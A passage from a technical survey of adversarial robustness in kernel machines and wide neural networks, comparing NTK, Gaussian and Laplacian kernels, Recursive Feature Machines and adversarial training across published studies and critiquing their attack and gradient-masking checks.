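A network's architecture can make it fragile even without noise. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Ge, Singla and colleagues, 2021) shows this using the NTKs of fully connected and convolutional networks. In one example, the two training images are a white dot and a black dot on a grey background, and both kinds of infinitely wide network have a linear decision boundary.

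Let grey be 0, white +1 and black −1. A fully connected network can rely entirely on the pixel with the dot, which puts each image at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A network that ignores the position of the dot must give every pixel the same weight, which reduces the distance to 1/√d for an image with d pixels. For a 784-pixel image, the distance is 0.036, and changing every pixel by 1/784 is enough to reach the boundary. Ge and colleagues also found that shift invariance reduced robustness in experiments with real datasets and realistic networks. Tsilivis and colleagues' tests can't confirm this for kernels, because their fully connected and convolutional kernels both scored about zero.

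In *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2024) found that a very large number of features can increase the robust error of adversarially trained random-features models. They derived an exact formula for this error in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of features grow in proportion. The universal law makes many parameters necessary for smooth interpolation, but it doesn't rule out this increase, because it concerns the steepness needed to fit the training data rather than the error on new attacked inputs.

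### Four causes of fragility

The theorems identify four main causes, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Cause | Result | What would help | Main limit for image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Wang and colleagues | Cancel the initial output or let the weights move further | The width condition requires an enormous input dimension |
| Interpolation | Hou and colleagues | Stop training early | Training images rarely lie within the budget of a test image |
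| Label noise | Hao and Zhang | Use cleaner labels | The main theorem is for linear regression |
| Architecture | Bombari and colleagues | Choose an even nonlinearity | The positive result allows only small training sets and moderate widths |

The causes of poor robustness overlap. In Hou's theorem, interpolation harms robustness only because the labels are noisy. The result on random features depends on both noise and a nonlinearity with a nonzero average slope. In the universal law, the cause is a combination of noise, a close fit and too few parameters.

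None of these theorems proves that the ReLU NTK must be as fragile on MNIST as Tsilivis and colleagues found, because their predictor has no random initial output, MNIST has very few wrong labels, and other training digits are almost never within reach of the attack. The architecture and non-robust features in the digits both remain plausible causes. To help separate these explanations, one could fit NTKs with even and non-even nonlinearities to the full dataset and attack both with PGD at several budgets.

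## Gaussian, Laplacian and feature-learning kernels under the same attacks

The near-zero results for kernel machines all come from the kernels of wide neural networks. Attacks on the Gaussian kernel began earlier, in studies of support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM is a kernel machine trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when a training example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Most training points therefore get zero weight, and the rest are the support vectors.

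### Early attacks on support vector machines

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors took as input a list of about 100 keyword counts for each file. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, and used gradient descent to lower the detector's score. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. Gaussian SVMs withstood more added keywords but also failed.

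Neural networks seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM in these tests. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known harmless files, it became more successful against both the networks and a Gaussian SVM. The networks' apparent robustness was therefore largely due to gradient masking. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that an attacker who doesn't know the SVM's decision function can still evade it reliably by attacking a substitute.

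Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found a similar problem with Gaussian SVMs. They trained SVMs on 10,000 MNIST digits and ran the attack for 30 steps. Reducing the length scale σ from about 3.2 to 1 raised clean accuracy from 87.2% to 94.8% and lowered the attack's success rate from 91.8% to 24.4%, so a narrower kernel appeared to improve both accuracy and robustness.

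The first attack only lowered the score of the predicted class. With a narrow kernel, this can move an image away from the training points of its own class without bringing it closer to any other. The second attack lowered the ratio f₁/f₂ of the two highest class scores. It succeeded on every image at σ = 1, with an average total change of about 18, or 0.023 per pixel if spread evenly.

When both scores are positive, the gradient of the ratio points in the same direction as

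∇f₁/f₁ − ∇f₂/f₂.

Dividing each gradient by its own score prevents the nearer class from dominating. In the earlier example, an image is at distance 5 from a training point x₁ of its own class and, in a perpendicular direction, at distance 6 from a point x₂ of another class. At σ = 0.5, an attack on the difference between the scores almost ignores x₂. For the ratio, the expression above equals (x₁ − x₂)/σ², so lowering the ratio moves the image in the direction from x₁ to x₂, which is the shortest route to the boundary at any length scale.

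The ratio attack is less effective when the second-highest score is negative. On a set of postal digits where it was negative, the ratio attack still succeeded on 71.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for the first attack. Yadav and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a less smooth kernel is substantially more robust, but the ratio attack eliminated that advantage on MNIST.

Wang's master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021), used linear and Gaussian kernels and concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to kernels, which they attributed to the Laplacian kernel and to proper tuning of the Gaussian one.

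### A larger comparison

Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with networks mainly on three greyscale image datasets with ten classes each: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits from the same source as MNIST). They also ran smaller tests on colour images and tabular data.

The kernels belong to the Matérn family, which has a length scale σ and a smoothness parameter ν. Setting ν = 1/2 gives the Laplacian kernel, and letting ν go to infinity gives the Gaussian. Each kernel was trained with three losses: squared error (kernel ridge regression), hinge loss (an SVM) and cross-entropy (kernel logistic regression). The neural networks were fully connected models with two to five layers, the small convolutional network LeNet-5, and the much larger WideResNet-28-10.

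For the kernel machines and fully connected networks, the researchers tried many settings and kept the model with the highest clean accuracy on validation images. Ignoring robustness in this choice is appropriate for a comparison of standard training. The PGD attack took 100 steps of size ε/10, with ℓ∞ budgets ε of up to 55/255.

These are their PGD results, in per cent, for models trained in the standard way:

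| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.57 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98.61 | 94.99 | 30.65 | 0.05 |
| LeNet-5 | 90.54 | 26.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 95.49 | 87.34 | 57.57 | 4.06 |
| Laplacian, squared error | 90.26 | 66.33 | 30.35 | 3.20 | 92.62 | 86.67 | 69.53 | 13.52 |
| Laplacian, hinge | 90.01 | 69.11 | 34.76 | 4.50 | 90.54 | 82.89 | 60.43 | 11.37 |
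| Laplacian, cross-entropy | 88.18 | 73.03 | 48.19 | 30.61 | 92.26 | 85.08 | 62.61 | 12.49 |
| Gaussian, hinge | 89.62 | 50.67 | 8.29 | 0.01 | 93.14 | 82.99 | 49.51 | 3.89 |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel machines are much more robust than the neural networks. Laplacian ridge regression has nearly the same clean accuracy as LeNet-5 but is 39 percentage points more accurate under attack at 8/255. The gap can be even larger when the task is to separate two classes. In classifying T-shirts and bags under attack at 20/255, Gaussian logistic regression is 70.3 points more accurate than a fully connected network.

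The claim that kernel machines are consistently more robust than standard networks doesn't hold at small budgets on KMNIST or QMNIST. On KMNIST at 8/255, both convolutional networks beat every kernel machine in the table, and the WideResNet leads by more than eight points. The Laplacian kernels are ahead at 20/255 and 40/255, but the Gaussian SVM is behind LeNet-5 at all three budgets. On QMNIST at 8/255, the WideResNet has 98.31%, Laplacian ridge regression 96.52% and LeNet-5 96.42%. The Laplacian kernel is ahead at 20/255, with 89.59% compared with 79.66% for LeNet-5.

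Robust accuracy can depend more on the dataset than on the model. The standard WideResNet's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 94.99% on KMNIST but 0.02% on FashionMNIST, and another standard WideResNet scores 0.00% on CIFAR-10. Characters and digits are mostly black and white, so small changes in brightness leave most of the signal intact.

### The gap at 40/255

The largest advantage over adversarially trained networks is on KMNIST at 40/255, where Yadav and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

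| Model | Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, cross-entropy | standard | 73.4% |
| LeNet-5 | adversarial | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | adversarial | 20.1% |
| Gaussian, hinge | standard | 16.2% |
| Gaussian, squared error | standard | 12.5% |

The figure for the Gaussian SVM is uncertain, since their detailed results give 3.89% at the same budget.

The two networks were trained adversarially on KMNIST at a budget of 16/255, so at 40/255 the attacker can change each pixel two and a half times as much as in training. The result shows that these networks generalise poorly to much larger attacks, but it doesn't show that an undefended kernel machine matches adversarial training at 40/255. The networks' training budgets were 8/255 on FashionMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST, so the same caution applies to the largest attack budgets on those datasets. In ℓ2 tests, Laplacian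 ridge regression performed about as well as networks adversarially trained at a radius of 1.

Neither the Gaussian kernel nor the cross-entropy loss alone can explain the 73.4%. The Gaussian kernel with squared error has 12.5%, and the Laplacian kernel with cross-entropy has 12.49%. Something about the combination must be responsible, possibly the length scale or how closely the model fits its training data.

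An incomplete fit is a plausible explanation for the logistic models' robustness. Yadav and colleagues trained these models by gradient descent and tuned the learning rate. If training stopped before the models fit the fragile patterns with small eigenvalues, they should be more robust but less accurate. Their clean accuracy is lower than that of most of the other models. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian logistic model has 86.95%, compared with 89.62% for the Gaussian SVM and 90.54% for LeNet-5. If this explanation is right, much of the robustness comes from when training stopped, and a network or another kernel might become more robust in the same way.

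The 73.4% could also be an overestimate. Logistic regression scores are unbounded, so the softmax can saturate, and the attacks did not include AutoAttack's DLR loss, which avoids this problem.

### How much the masking checks show

As evidence against gradient masking in ordinary kernel machines, Yadav and colleagues report that SPSA, the black-box attack, always did less damage than PGD. However, their published check of Gaussian logistic regression covers FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, the source of the 73.4% figure. On KMNIST they did check an adversarially trained version of that model, and SPSA was again weaker than PGD.

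SPSA was a weak attack in these tests. It averaged 16 random directions per step, or 32 for logistic regression, in a space of 784 pixels. With 16 directions, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is typically about √(16/799), or 0.14. Against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, SPSA reduced accuracy to 58.86%, while PGD reduced it to 3.89%. Any PGD result below 58.86% would have passed the comparison with SPSA, so this check could miss a serious failure of PGD. SPSA also used the cross-entropy loss, so a saturated softmax would weaken it too.

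They ran neither Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack nor a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted labels and so needs no gradient or smooth loss. A test at a budget of 0.5, where true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%, would be especially useful for the Laplacian logistic model, because its accuracy on FashionMNIST falls slowly at large budgets, from 33.83% at 32/255 to 26.00% at 55/255.

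Poor gradients are less likely to affect the results for the Laplacian kernel than those for a narrow Gaussian, because the Laplacian's similarity falls more gradually with distance. With training points at distances 5 and 6 and σ = 0.5, the farther point contributes about seven times less to the Laplacian's gradient, compared with three billion times less for the Gaussian. Both points therefore influence PGD from the first step. This makes the Laplacian kernel's lead on FashionMNIST the most convincing result in the study, though stronger attacks could still reduce that lead.

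Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change that fools each model on each image, by repeating the attack at different budgets. For the median KMNIST image, fooling logistic regression took nearly twice as large a change as fooling the adversarially trained networks. On FashionMNIST they used 388 images that every model classified correctly. Leaving out images that a model gets wrong without an attack favours the less accurate models, which include logistic regression. The test also uses the same gradient attack, so any gradient masking would affect it too.

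They acknowledge, among other limitations, that they tested simple datasets on which kernel machines can compete with networks, considered only ℓp attacks on images, and proved no guarantees.

### Random features

A random-features model avoids comparing each input with every training point. For the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, each random function is a cosine, cos(w · x + b), with a random frequency vector w and a random phase b. With enough functions, the average product of each function's values at two inputs approaches the kernel, up to a constant factor.

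For the Gaussian kernel, robustness rose steadily with the number of features. With 50,000 features and cross-entropy training, the model's accuracy on FashionMNIST was 89.66% on clean images, 42.91% under PGD at 8/255 and 49.19% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues think this trend casts doubt on the practical relevance of Hassani and Javanmard's theorem that too many features can harm robustness. But the theorem concerns adversarially trained regression models, so the two results don't directly conflict.

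For the Laplacian kernel, the same kind of model shows severe gradient masking. These are the results on KMNIST with 50,000 features:

| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 40/255 | 71.15% | 8.07% |

The Laplacian kernel's frequencies come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extremely large values fairly often. For 784-pixel images, about one frequency vector in a hundred is longer than 2,200/σ, and its cosine goes through a full cycle when the image moves only 0.003σ in that direction. These features add steep slopes to the gradient, but the slopes reverse over such short distances that they are of little use to PGD. SPSA compares the loss at two separate points, which limits the influence of the fastest oscillations.

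This result does not show that the exact Laplacian kernel has the same problem, because that kernel is smooth away from the training points. But it shows how misleading high accuracy under PGD can be. At 40/255 on KMNIST, this fragile model's accuracy under PGD was almost as high as the 73.4% reported for Gaussian logistic regression.

### Kernels that learn a metric

Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2024, are kernel machines that can learn features. They replace the ordinary distance between two inputs with

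√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)),

where M is a matrix learned from the training data. Training alternates between fitting the weights and updating M:

1. Start with the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance, and fit kernel ridge regression.
2. Compute the gradient of each output with respect to the input at every training point.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, add the results over the outputs, and set M to the average over the training points.
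4. Fit the weights again with the new distance, and repeat.

The update stretches the directions in which the outputs change most. If the outputs typically change ten times as fast in one direction as in another, a step in the first direction becomes ten times as long as the same step in the second under the learned metric. This helps the model ignore irrelevant variation, but a small attack in an important direction now moves the input further in that metric.

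Comparing an RFM with a fixed kernel tests feature learning more directly than comparing a kernel with a network, since the base kernel and the data stay the same. Yadav and colleagues tried up to five rounds of RFM updates. On FashionMNIST the RFM was about as robust as ridge regression with a fixed kernel, but on KMNIST and QMNIST the fixed kernel was clearly more robust. For the Laplacian kernel, more rounds reduced robust accuracy.

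The trade-off is clearest on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 0.05, the results were:

| Budget | Fixed kernel | RFM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.56% | 82.46% |
| 2/255 | 53.86% | 56.59% |
| 4/255 | 46.01% | 36.08% |
| 8/255 | 34.44% | 21.29% |
| 20/255 | 21.27% | 9.77% |
| 55/255 | 13.58% | 1.40% |

Feature learning adds 20 points of clean accuracy, but the RFM is less robust than the fixed kernel at perturbations of 4/255 and above. Yadav and colleagues still found that the Gaussian RFM did best overall on SVHN, partly because the fixed kernel with the highest clean accuracy used different settings from the one in the table.

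These results fit the idea that learned features make networks more fragile, but updating M can change the kernel's effective length scale as well as the directions it weights most. For example, multiplying M by 4 doubles every distance, which has the same effect as halving σ. Dividing M by its average diagonal entry after each update would help separate the two effects.

The fixed kernel's slow decline on SVHN also needs checking. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 3,072 values by 4/255 moves an image by a distance of 0.87. At σ = 0.05, the kernel similarity between the original and perturbed images is then about 10⁻⁶⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient would vanish and PGD would stall. The clean accuracy of 62.56% suggests that the images may have been scaled differently inside the kernel, but the SPSA checks covered only the three greyscale datasets,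 not SVHN.

### CIFAR-10 and tabular data

On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes versus frogs and dogs versus ships. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to four percentage points. LeNet-5 performed about as well as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and better under ℓ∞ attacks. These results don't support their summary that kernel machines were consistently more robust than both types of network on CIFAR-10. All five tasks are also easier than telling ten classes apart.

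The results on tabular data are mixed too. Altered table entries must remain plausible, so the researchers used an attack that respects limits on each column and relations between columns. At the largest attack budget, ridge regression had 85.9% accuracy on a bank marketing dataset and a fully connected network had 64.6%. On census data, the network led by 60.0% to 40.0%. On a phishing dataset, the RFM had the highest accuracy at 41.8%, followed by ridge regression at 32.2% and the network at 31.5%.

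These figures include only the altered examples that satisfied all the constraints, so each model's accuracy is measured on a different set of examples. On the phishing data, ridge regression's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 36.8% as the budget tripled, whereas true robust accuracy on a fixed test set can't rise as the budget grows.

### Length scale, smoothness and ridge

A short length scale helped most clearly with the Laplacian kernel at large budgets, though it sometimes reduced clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect of length scale was less regular and depended on the dataset. A large ridge penalty could help on the three greyscale datasets but gave no consistent benefit on SVHN.

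Yadav and colleagues also varied the smoothness ν while keeping σ and the ridge penalty fixed. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. Smoothness describes how a function behaves over very short distances, while an attack moves the input a finite distance, so a smoother function does not necessarily change less under attack.

Kernels with the same σ also differ in how quickly similarity falls with distance. At a distance of 5σ, the Laplacian similarity is 0.7%, while the Gaussian similarity is 0.0004%. The less smooth kernels therefore give distant training points more influence. A fairer test of smoothness would tune σ separately for each ν.

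### How this compares with the near-zero NTK results

Yadav and colleagues did not test a neural tangent kernel. Their experiments differ from those of Tsilivis and colleagues and of Tsilivis and Kempe in several ways:

| | NTK experiments | Gaussian and Laplacian experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Length scale | set by the architecture | tuned for clean accuracy |
| Loss | squared error | squared error, hinge or cross-entropy |
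| Greyscale images | MNIST | FashionMNIST, KMNIST, QMNIST |
| Greyscale budget | 0.3 | up to 55/255, about 0.22 |
| Colour images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN and five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes |

Differences in attack budget explain much of the apparent conflict between the results on greyscale images. The NTK scored 0.07% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. On the very similar QMNIST digits, Laplacian ridge regression scored 89.59% at 20/255, 61.80% at 32/255 and 30.93% at 40/255 (about 0.16). At 0.3, nearly twice that last budget, it would probably score close to zero as well. The two results therefore don't show that the Laplacian kernel is more robust than the NTK.

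On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8/255 allows a closer comparison, but the tasks differ. Three-layer NTKs had between 0.10% and 2.50% accuracy under FGSM on ten classes, and there is no ten-class result for the Gaussian or Laplacian kernel. In the two-class tests, these kernels were only slightly more robust than fully connected networks, which is much weaker evidence for the robustness of kernel machines than the FashionMNIST results.

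### The Laplacian kernel and the NTK share a function space

Chen and Xu proved in 2020 that, on the unit sphere, the Laplacian kernel and the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network with bias terms have reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces that contain the same functions. This seems to make the missing NTK test less important.

Both kernels depend only on the angle between two points on the sphere, so they have the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics. These are waves on the sphere, ordered by how rapidly they vary. The eigenvalues of both kernels fall at the same rate as the waves become more rapid, so the ratio between them stays within fixed limits. There are therefore positive constants a and b such that

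a‖f‖_Laplacian ≤ ‖f‖_NTK ≤ b‖f‖_Laplacian

for every function f in the space.

But the theorem only concerns which functions are available, and robustness depends on which of them training selects. Ridge regression minimises the training error plus λ‖f‖², so with two kernels that have different norms, it can select different functions from the same space. For example, changing the Laplacian kernel's σ leaves its function space the same, but Yadav and colleagues found that doing so can change robust accuracy considerably.

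A short calculation suggests that the NTK behaves like a Laplacian kernel with a very long length scale, at least for nearby points. For two points on the unit sphere a small angle θ apart, a Laplacian kernel with length scale σ gives a similarity of about 1 − θ/σ. The NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaled so that each point has a similarity of 1 to itself, gives about 1 − θ/(2π). The two match when σ = 2π, or about 6.3, whereas the sphere's diameter is only 2. Adding a second hidden layer halves the matching σ to about 3.1.

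A typical MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of about 9 when its pixels run from 0 to 1, so a σ of 3.1 on the unit sphere becomes about 28 in those units. The largest value Yadav and colleagues tried when selecting their ridge regression models was 6. Since shorter length scales made the Laplacian kernel more robust, the NTK might be more fragile than their tuned kernels even though they share a function space. Attacking a Laplacian kernel with σ near 28 alongside the NTK would test this. However, the two kernels match only for nearby inputs. At opposite points of the sphere, a Laplacian kernel with σ = 6.3 still has a similarity of 0.73, while the one-hidden-layer NTK has fallen to zero.

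The theorem also assumes that every input has length 1. An ℓ∞ attack usually changes an image's length, which affects the two kernels differently. If the network has no bias terms, doubling an input's length doubles its NTK similarity to every other point, whereas its Laplacian similarity to another point depends only on the distance between them.

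## Adversarial training of networks and of kernels

Adversarial training fits a model to inputs that an attack keeps altering as the model trains. It is the strongest defence known in practice, and it also helps to test whether a fixed kernel contributes to the fragility of wide networks. If a fixed kernel does contribute, training that produces a robust network should change the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK).

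### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training aims to solve

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where w contains all the network's parameters. The attack handles the inner maximum and training handles the outer minimum. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
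3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, treating the perturbations as constants, and take one step that lowers the loss.
4. Discard the attacked images, because the updated network may have different weak points.

By Danskin's theorem, treating the perturbations as constants gives the exact gradient of the inner maximum if each δᵢ is the unique worst perturbation, even though the perturbations depend on the weights. PGD finds only an approximately worst δᵢ, so the gradient is also approximate.

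A linear classifier shows what the training does. The worst attack lowers the correct class's lead by ε‖w‖₁. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and ε = 8/255, an average image with a lead of 1.54 enters the loss as if its lead were only 0.57. The update to weight wⱼ is then proportional to

y·xⱼ − ε·sign(wⱼ).

If the pixel values are centred between the classes, y·xⱼ averages half the class difference at pixel j. A pixel with a class difference of 0.1 contributes 0.05, which exceeds ε, so its weight tends to grow. A pixel with a difference of 0.04 contributes 0.02, which is below ε, so its weight tends to shrink towards zero. Adversarial training therefore stops the model from using the faint differences that standard training would add up.

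The attack slows training. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one, although the total computation also depends on the number of updates. On FashionMNIST, Yadav and colleagues needed about 240 seconds to train LeNet-5 in the standard way and 720 seconds to train it adversarially. For a fully connected network, the time rose from 300 to 900 seconds.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy as well. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was about seven points less accurate than the standard WideResNet on RobustBench. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that this happens because perturbing the training images shifts the NTK that governs learning on clean ones. But their theorem assumes random perturbations that don't depend on the network, and random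 noise has a very different effect from an attack. A more direct explanation is that the network loses features that are useful but fragile.

### How the kernel changes

To see how adversarial training changes the NTK of an ordinary network, Tsilivis and Kempe trained a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, once on clean images and once on images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Throughout training, they computed the matrix K of NTK similarities among the images in one batch.

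They compared the matrices from two stages of training with the distance

1 − Tr(K₁K₂ᵀ) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it measures how far the kernel has rotated and ignores its size.

In both kinds of training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training it rotated further, but it stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. The standard kernel kept growing until much later, and its norm ended up orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe think this makes sense, because a robust model should less readily treat two images as similar.

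However, the difference in size is weak evidence about robustness. In a ReLU network with seven layers of weights and no bias terms, making every weight 50% larger multiplies the NTK by 1.5¹², or about 130, without changing any predicted class. A standard network could develop a very large kernel because its weights keep growing after it has fitted the training images.

The eigenvalues are more informative, since rescaling the kernel doesn't affect their relative sizes. Tsilivis and Kempe measured the share of the 20 largest,

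(λ₁² + … + λ₂₀²) / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

Under PGD training, this share rose further than in standard training and stayed higher, and the top eigenvectors rotated more. In the fixed kernels studied earlier, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the robust ones. If that also holds here, adversarial training both changes the most robust features and makes the network rely on them more. But the earlier finding came from kernels fitted to clean images, and the top features of a changing kernel may not be equally robust.

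The results on MNIST were similar, except that the share of the top eigenvalues fell below its level in standard training when the training attack was FGSM instead of PGD. Tsilivis and Kempe think this is related to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

In other experiments, the kernel also changes mainly at the start, but the difference in timing is less clear. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs and found that the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs in both standard and adversarial training. Li and colleagues used the same architecture with three kinds of adversarial training. In all three, and in standard training, the kernel stayed almost unchanged from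 about epoch 10 to epoch 100, when they cut the learning rate.

The earlier settling that Tsilivis and Kempe observed may therefore depend on the network or the training settings. Their learning rate was 0.01, compared with 0.1 in Li and colleagues' experiments. The growth of the standard kernel is compatible with all three studies, because the distance they used does not depend on the kernel's size.

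Loo and colleagues also switched some networks from standard to adversarial training after 50 epochs. The kernel changed again, but much less than at the start of training. They conclude that the kernel a network learns from clean images is closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one. Standard training therefore seems to make some of the same changes to the kernel as adversarial training, even though the resulting network has no robustness.

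### Training on a frozen kernel

To find out whether the robustness comes from the kernel or from the attacked images, Loo and colleagues separated the two. They first trained a ResNet-18 for t epochs, either in the standard way or adversarially, which gave weights w_t. They then froze the gradients at w_t and trained a new model,

g(x) = (w − w_t) · ∇_w f(x; w_t),

for 100 epochs on clean images only. This model is linear in w, and its kernel is the NTK of the first network at epoch t. It starts from an output of zero, so it inherits the kernel but none of the first network's predictions.

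With t = 100, they measured these robust accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10:

| Data | Training of the first network | First network | New model on its frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 51.77% | 55.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | near 0% | 41.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 24.42% | 27.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | near 0% | 14.16% |

The new models built on adversarial kernels were trained without attacked images, yet they were slightly more robust than the networks that supplied their kernels. A kernel from about the tenth epoch of adversarial training gave even higher robustness on CIFAR-10, at 62.09%. An adversarially trained network's robustness can therefore come largely from its features. However, the new models lost some clean accuracy, so a looser fit to the training images may account for part of the gain.

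The result for standard kernels is more surprising. Loo and colleagues attribute it to the network doing most of its fitting early in training, while its kernel is still fragile. The network's output adds up what it learned with every kernel along the way. By about epoch 30 it has essentially fitted the data, so the more robust kernel it has by then contributes little, whereas the new model uses only this late kernel.

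This complicates the idea that learned features make networks fragile. In Recursive Feature Machines, learning a metric often reduced robustness at larger perturbation budgets, whereas here feature learning produced a kernel that supports fairly robust predictions. But the 41.41% figure varied widely between runs (±9.75 points) and was measured only against PGD.

Tsilivis and Kempe froze the kernel at the start of adversarial training, after 25 epochs or after 50 epochs, and then continued training on attacked images. Training did not collapse, but it made little further progress, and the earlier they froze the kernel, the wider the gap between clean and robust accuracy. A good kernel evidently takes some time to develop.

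Loo and colleagues report a much better result for adversarial training on a fixed kernel, with 76.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Their fully adversarially trained network scored 24 points lower. Freezing the kernel limits how much training can adapt, so such a large advantage probably has another cause, such as overfitting in the full network.

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer a theory in which adversarial training removes a "dense mixture" from each unit in the hidden layer. During standard training, each unit learns a useful feature but also accumulates this mixture, which is a small amount of very many other features. The mixture barely affects the network's output on clean images, but an attacker can exploit it.

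For example, suppose there are 1,000 perpendicular feature directions and one hidden unit to detect each. Every unit's weight vector also includes 0.03 times each of the other 999 directions. If a clean image contains ten features of strength 1 with random signs, these extra components typically change a unit's input by only about 0.1. Suppose an attacker then makes a change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all 1,000 directions. Each feature changes by only 0.016, but the extra components cause every unit's input to change by about 0.49. Without them, the same attack would change each input by 0.016, and a modest threshold would keep the units from responding.

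Allen-Zhu and Li study a two-layer ReLU network under a particular model of the data. They prove that perturbations of some radius can fool the network after standard training, but that adversarial training makes it robust to every perturbation of that radius, even if the training attack is a simple one-step gradient method. They also prove that the network's NTK cannot be robust at that radius, whatever method fits its weights, so robustness in this setting requires changing the features. The theorem covers one kernel and one kind of data, so it does not rule out robust kernel machines in general.

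### Wide networks that stay close to their kernel

Adversarial training can still reduce the robust loss, which is the loss on attacked images, without much feature learning. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network in the kernel regime converges to a small robust loss on the training data. Their proof needs a width that grows exponentially with the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) lowers the required width to a polynomial and covers ReLU networks without an extra projection step.

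These theorems don't necessarily contradict the one by Wang and colleagues, in which every network in the lazy regime is fragile even after adversarial training. That theorem limits both the network's width and how far each unit's weights may move. Gao and colleagues' networks are too wide for it, and the weights of the robust networks in the later proof may move too far from their starting point. Also, a small robust loss on training images does not show that a network is robust on new ones.

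The gap between training and test images matters because of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while still rising on training images. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, show that long adversarial training can cause this in the kernel regime. With squared loss, a wide network eventually returns to the solution that standard training would have given.

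The attack may be part of the reason. The gradient of the squared loss at a training image is proportional to the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Once the network fits the label exactly, the gradient is zero, and an attack that starts at the image and follows the gradient doesn't move. From then on, adversarial training is the same as standard training. Random starting points would avoid this failure.

### Adversarial training of kernel machines

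For a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, adversarial training can change only the weights. The problem is to find the function f in the kernel's function space that minimises

Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖f‖² subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

In standard training, the representer theorem reduces this search to finding n weights. Any f splits into a weighted sum of the similarities k(·, xᵢ) and a remainder that is zero at every training point. The loss depends only on f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), so deleting the remainder leaves the loss unchanged and makes the norm smaller.

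With an attacker, the loss also depends on f everywhere within ε of each training point. The remainder may be nonzero there and may help to make f robust, so deleting it could now increase the loss. The best f might need terms centred on attacked images, which themselves depend on f.

Yadav and colleagues get around this by approximating the attack to first order. For two classes and an ℓ∞ budget, the attack then raises the loss at xᵢ by

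ε · |L′(f(xᵢ))| · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁,

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The approximate problem depends on f only through its values and gradients at the training points, so a finite formula is possible again:

f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ · ∇ₓᵢ k(x, xᵢ)].

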